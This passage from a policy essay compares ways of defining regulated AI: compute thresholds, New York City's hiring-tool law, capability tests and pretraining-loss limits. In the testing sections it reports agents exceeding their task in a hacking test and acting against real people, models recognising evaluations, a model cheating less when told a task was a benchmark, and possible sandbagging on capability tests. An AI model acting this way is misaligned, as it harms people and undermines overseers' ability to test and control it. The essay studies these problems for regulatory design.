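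But a relative threshold can exempt new models just because another company has trained a larger one. If the largest run is 5 × 10²⁶, the law covers models above 5 × 10²⁵. When one company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶, and a rival's new models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ are no longer covered, although they are no safer than before. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which companies rarely publish. An agency could require confidential reports and announce a threshold each January for the coming year, so that developers could plan. It would still be selecting models by rank, which is also the weakness of the AI Act's comparison with "the most advanced models".

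Counting rules can account for some of the missing compute. The table shows a hypothetical model. Pre-training it took 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and training it to reason took 2 × 10²⁵. Generating artificial training data took another 2 × 10²⁵, and the teacher model that produced the data had taken 2 × 10²⁶ to train.

| What the law counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler recommend | 7 × 10²⁵ | No |
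| Pre-training and later training | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also the generation of training data, as under the AI Act | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Also the teacher's training | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Generating synthetic data can account for a large part of a model's total training compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, according to Epoch AI. There are good reasons to count this compute and the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers while it learns. Both processes add to the model's capabilities, and a developer that runs them itself can measure the compute they use.

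Counting the teacher's training compute is harder to defend. It would close the gap for distillation, but a hospital that trained a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would count as a frontier developer. It also may not be possible, because most developers who use another company's model as a teacher, as Phi-4's did with GPT-4o, cannot find out how much compute was used to train it. A law could instead cover students above a modest size if their teacher was a frontier model. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had roughly this rule, but legislators removed its provision on distilled models.

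An operation spent on reasoning training may add much more capability than one spent on pre-training, but the law counts them equally, and a longer list of what to count would not change that. Drafters could give reasoning training a higher weight, as export officials did for vector processors, but nobody has good evidence for what the weight should be, and it would change with each new method. Another measure, "effective compute", adjusts the total for better algorithms, so that 10²⁵ operations with methods ten times more efficient count as 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Officials would have to know each company's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

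The remaining fix is to combine compute with other measures. Heim and Koessler suggest capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and user counts, to catch those people rely on most. Neither measure is available before training, so they would keep compute as the initial filter and apply the other two afterwards. This works for models above the threshold but misses a distilled model far below it, because nobody would have to run the tests.

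A law could cover such a model by making a high test result sufficient by itself, as the May version of SB 1047 did. Developers below the compute threshold would then have to do at least some cheap testing to find out whether the law applied to them. This would increase the burden on small firms and remove some of the certainty that makes compute attractive. Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations or applications. Regulating organisations has some merit here, since Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory uses much of its compute on experiments that don't count towards any single model's training, so its total compute may be a better guide to what it will soon be able to build than the size of its latest model.

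## Defining by what a system does or can do

Functional definitions, based on what a system is used for or how well it performs, are meant to track harm more closely than training compute does. New York City has enforced a use-based definition for more than three years, which provides some evidence of how one works in practice.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to reduce bias in software that helps employers hire and promote people. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias, and must publish the results and tell candidates that the tool is being used. The accuracy of these tools was also a concern. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an interview app's questions only in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competency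 in English.

The definition first requires a computational process that comes from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and produces a score, classification or recommendation. A regression that an employer used to rank job applicants would qualify as a statistical model, so nobody would have to decide whether it was AI. But the employer must also use the output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That phrase could cover almost any score a recruiter sees, or only scores that largely determine the decision.

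The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection chose a narrow reading. Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144*, a guide from a hiring-software company, records two rounds of proposed rules, two public hearings and two postponements before enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Under the final rules, a tool counts only if the employer does at least one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
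- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose the lender hires clerks by the formula

total = 0.34 × software score + 0.33 × interview + 0.33 × references.

The law applies because the software's score has the largest weight. If the lender gives each of the three criteria equal weight, the law no longer applies, although almost every candidate keeps the same rank. Few employers have a formula, and a recruiter who glances at a score before an interview would struggle to say how much it counted.

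### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13. SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless".

The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may give its tool too little weight for the law to apply, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell which, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

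Employers' discretion may also affect which audits the public sees. Auditors report an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If software recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. US officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above that. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer that disliked its result could also have decided that its recruiters did not rely on the tool much, and published nothing.

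In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. According to AI Audits USA, the department has since promised to enforce the law more actively. AI Audits USA also cites a 2025 study that found three firms had carried out more than half of the published audits.

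Better enforcement would help, but the definition makes enforcement difficult. An inspector can learn from invoices that an employer bought a ranking tool. To show that the law applies, the inspector must also establish how far recruiters relied on the ranking, and must do so mainly from the recruiters' own accounts.

### Colorado, California and Britain

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set a lower threshold, covering AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. A factor was substantial if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. An AI system's score that counted for one third of a hiring decision would meet that test, because it could change who gets the job.

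The state's current statute, SB 26-189, concerns "automated decision-making technology". The Center for Data Innovation groups it with California's rules on the same subject because both impose duties based on how people use a system rather than how they build it. The new term shifts the focus from intelligence to decisions, much as Schuett recommended, but it also requires someone to specify when a decision counts as automated.

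California's rules address that problem. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement counts only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The lender's clerk, who approves whatever the spreadsheet ranks highest, does not meet those conditions, so the lender could not avoid the rules by employing the clerk. An inspector would still have to find out how the clerk makes decisions in practice.

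The British government's white paper of March 2023 described AI by two traits, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of defining it strictly. People may be unable to see the patterns an adaptive system has learned from data, which makes its results hard to explain. An autonomous system can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for them. The government asked existing regulators, such as those for finance, medicines and workplace safety, to apply five general principles within their own fields, and did not create a separate AI regulator.

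The lender's regression is barely adaptive in this sense, because anyone can read its weights. That hardly matters in Britain, where the financial regulator supervises the lending anyway. The British description is vague, but this does little damage because no penalty depends on it. The weakness of the British approach is that a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until an organisation such as a bank or hospital starts using it.

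### Harm before any listed use

Every use-based law shares that weakness to some degree, because its duties begin when somebody puts a system to a listed use. Before then, a thief can copy a model's parameters, or the model can do harm while its developer or a government is testing it.

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents had gone beyond their assigned task during a test of their hacking skills and taken sustained action against real people. A law about consequential decisions would not have covered the agents, because they were not screening anyone for a job or a loan.

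Drafters can cover some of these cases by naming a use inside the laboratory. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training before they use frontier-advancing models for AI research. AI research is a use that need not involve anyone outside the company. But the rule would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so someone would first have to find out what each model can do.

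### Who tests, and on what

Under a capability-based definition, someone has to test whether a system qualifies. Developers know their models best, but they also have the strongest interest in the result. The June 2026 executive order has the NSA make the decision using a classified benchmark.

Government testing can also stop. After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI tightened the agents' internet access, added monitoring during tests and reconsidered their design. AISI resumed most of the work around the start of October. If a legal duty had depended on those tests, any model finished during the pause would have had to wait for a classification or go without one.

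Independent evaluators depend on the developer's cooperation. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR got extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Readers can use such a report, but a court deciding whether a law applied to a company would want to see the evidence.

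Testing what a system can do also requires suitable tasks. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that a law can define a capability test with specific criteria that anyone can measure, or in general terms that leave the evaluation to someone else. Specific criteria suit a regulation better than a statute, because officials will have to revise them often.

Even good tasks give uncertain results near a threshold. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and a model's true success rate is 48 per cent. By luck alone, the model will reach 50 in about 38 per cent of test runs. With 1,000 tasks and a threshold of 500, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. A bigger test is fairer, but realistic hacking tasks are expensive to write, and they lose their value if they leak into training data.

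### When the result arrives

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that regulation using a capability-based definition can control a model's release but can do little about the training run, because test results come only after training.

A result can also go out of date without any change to the model. One reason is that scores depend on how many attempts the tester allows. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

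1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw on each independent attempt, its chance of finding it at least once is 64 per cent in 20 attempts and over 99 per cent in 100. An attacker needs only one success and can often see which attempt worked. A law that depends on whether a model "can" find a flaw should therefore state how many attempts count and how much money the tester may spend on them.

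Better prompts and tools can raise scores too, so a test before release gives roughly a lower bound on what the model can do. Lawmakers could require new tests as techniques improve, but a model might then come under the law a year after its release, when thousands of people have already downloaded it.

### Models that recognise a test

A newer problem for testers is that some models notice they are being tested. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

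Noticing a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports trying a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, on a task built to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's cheating rate hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

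*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect from models trying to look good. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions.

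These experiments measured what models do, whereas a capability-based definition depends on what they can do. Still, a model that adjusts its behaviour to the apparent purpose of a test might also underperform on a test of hacking, and its low score would then exempt it from the law. Testers can check for this by briefly training the model on similar tasks, since a sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. This check requires time and access to the model's parameters.

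### What a developer should have known

If lawmakers based the definition on what developers actually know about their models instead of on test scores, developers would have a reason to test less. Suppose two companies have identical models that can help design a pathogen. One tests its model thoroughly and discovers this, and the other never checks. The definition would cover only the company that tested.

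A "should have known" clause covers both companies. Similarly, US export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and they allow officials to infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts. The clause in SB 1047 about performance a developer could "reasonably" expect applied a related idea to models in advance.

These clauses work best where an industry has established practices, because a court can then ask what a careful company would have done. A careful shipper, for example, checks who the customer is. It is much less clear what a careful AI developer would have tested for in a given month, and the answer may depend on research published a few weeks earlier. A small company would have to guess how much testing is enough, which brings back the vagueness that Schuett wanted to avoid.

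*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses a definition that depends on what regulators know. The US Toxic Substances Control Act treats a chemical as new if it is missing from a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency, and a company must notify the agency before making it. A law could likewise define a frontier model as one whose abilities officials do not yet understand, and remove it from the category once they do. This definition suits the idea of a frontier better than any fixed numerical threshold. It would be harder to apply than the chemical list because developers keep updating a model under the same name, while a chemical stays the same. Officials would also have to decide when they understood a model.

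### A limit on pretraining loss

Another measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by this measure. He proposed it for voluntary limits between companies, but a law could use it too.

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its loss over n tokens is

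L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is about 0.80. A perfect predictor would score 0. Perplexity is eᴸ, here about 2.2, so the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not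 know what they will be. At the recent pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

He proposed that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One milestone might be developing a successor to the tools now used to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

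A legal limit on loss would not go out of date in the way that the 10²⁶ limit on compute has, because a better training method lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss. Developers can also track loss during training, earlier than most capability tests are available, and stop at the limit.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, because companies split words into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.25. If one company's software treats the word as one token, the loss is 1.39. If another's splits it into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the prediction is equally good (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), but the average loss per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's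 models closer to any fixed limit. A regulator could fix this by measuring every model's loss per character on the same secret set of texts.

### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and gave reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. The main reason is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Developers can also change the loss figure by changing how they train and measure a model. And a cap on pretraining could lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

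His best evidence is a set of models with nearly the same loss but very different ability. Faisal reports the scores below, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
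| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | As above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | As above | 140 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) complained that nearly every major AI law was based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities. A limit on loss would rely on a similar assumption, although loss is a better measure of pretraining.

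How much would such a limit miss? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from the loss of its pretrained version and its release date. With the loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall, and

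6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 0.52.

A cap on loss could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models, though Ivanov is not sure it does. The effect might be smaller, because a company that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

Companies could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. If a model never produces the letter Z, it gives a probability of zero to every token containing one, so a single Z in the test makes the loss infinite, however capable the model is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and expect subtler versions, which only auditors with access to the training data and methods would catch. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, then make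 a sudden leap when it ended or somebody broke it. They still support the proposal because it would slow development somewhat and others could improve it later.

Kaplan would share data on loss but combine three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would place outside auditors inside companies to check them. This would cover models like o3, but it would bring back most of the difficulties with capability tests, because legal duties would again depend on results that arrive late and on models that may detect that they are being tested.

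### Five cases

The table below applies four tests separately to five hypothetical systems. The compute test covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as in the state laws. The capability test covers models that do well at tasks useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The use test covers systems used in decisions about jobs and loans, and the company-size test covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

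The large weak model is a hypothetical chatbot that a big company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but that is poor at every dangerous task. Real models have disappointed in milder ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI increased pretraining tenfold for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model.

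Two developers with modest funds each trained a dangerous model with 10²⁴ operations. A start-up with 20 employees made a small distilled model that is excellent at finding software flaws, and a university made a biology model that can help design toxins.

The unreleased model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, an amount that Kaplan's disclosure about Claude makes realistic. A large company uses the model only for its own AI research. It is better at that research than anything on the market, and it is also very good at cyberattacks. The hiring tool is a logistic regression that a small shop uses to rank applicants. It harms people only if it treats them unfairly, which the other three tests were not designed to detect.

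| System | Compute | Capability | Use | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large weak model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small distilled strong model | Not covered | Covered, if someone tests it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Biology model | Not covered, though the Biden order's 10²³ threshold for biology would have covered it | Covered, if the tests include biology | Not covered | Not covered |
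| Unreleased internal model | Not covered at 10²⁶, covered at 10²⁵ | Covered, if testers get access before release | Not covered, unless the law lists AI research as a use | Covered |
| Simple hiring tool | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but under New York City's rules only if the shop relies on it enough | Not covered |
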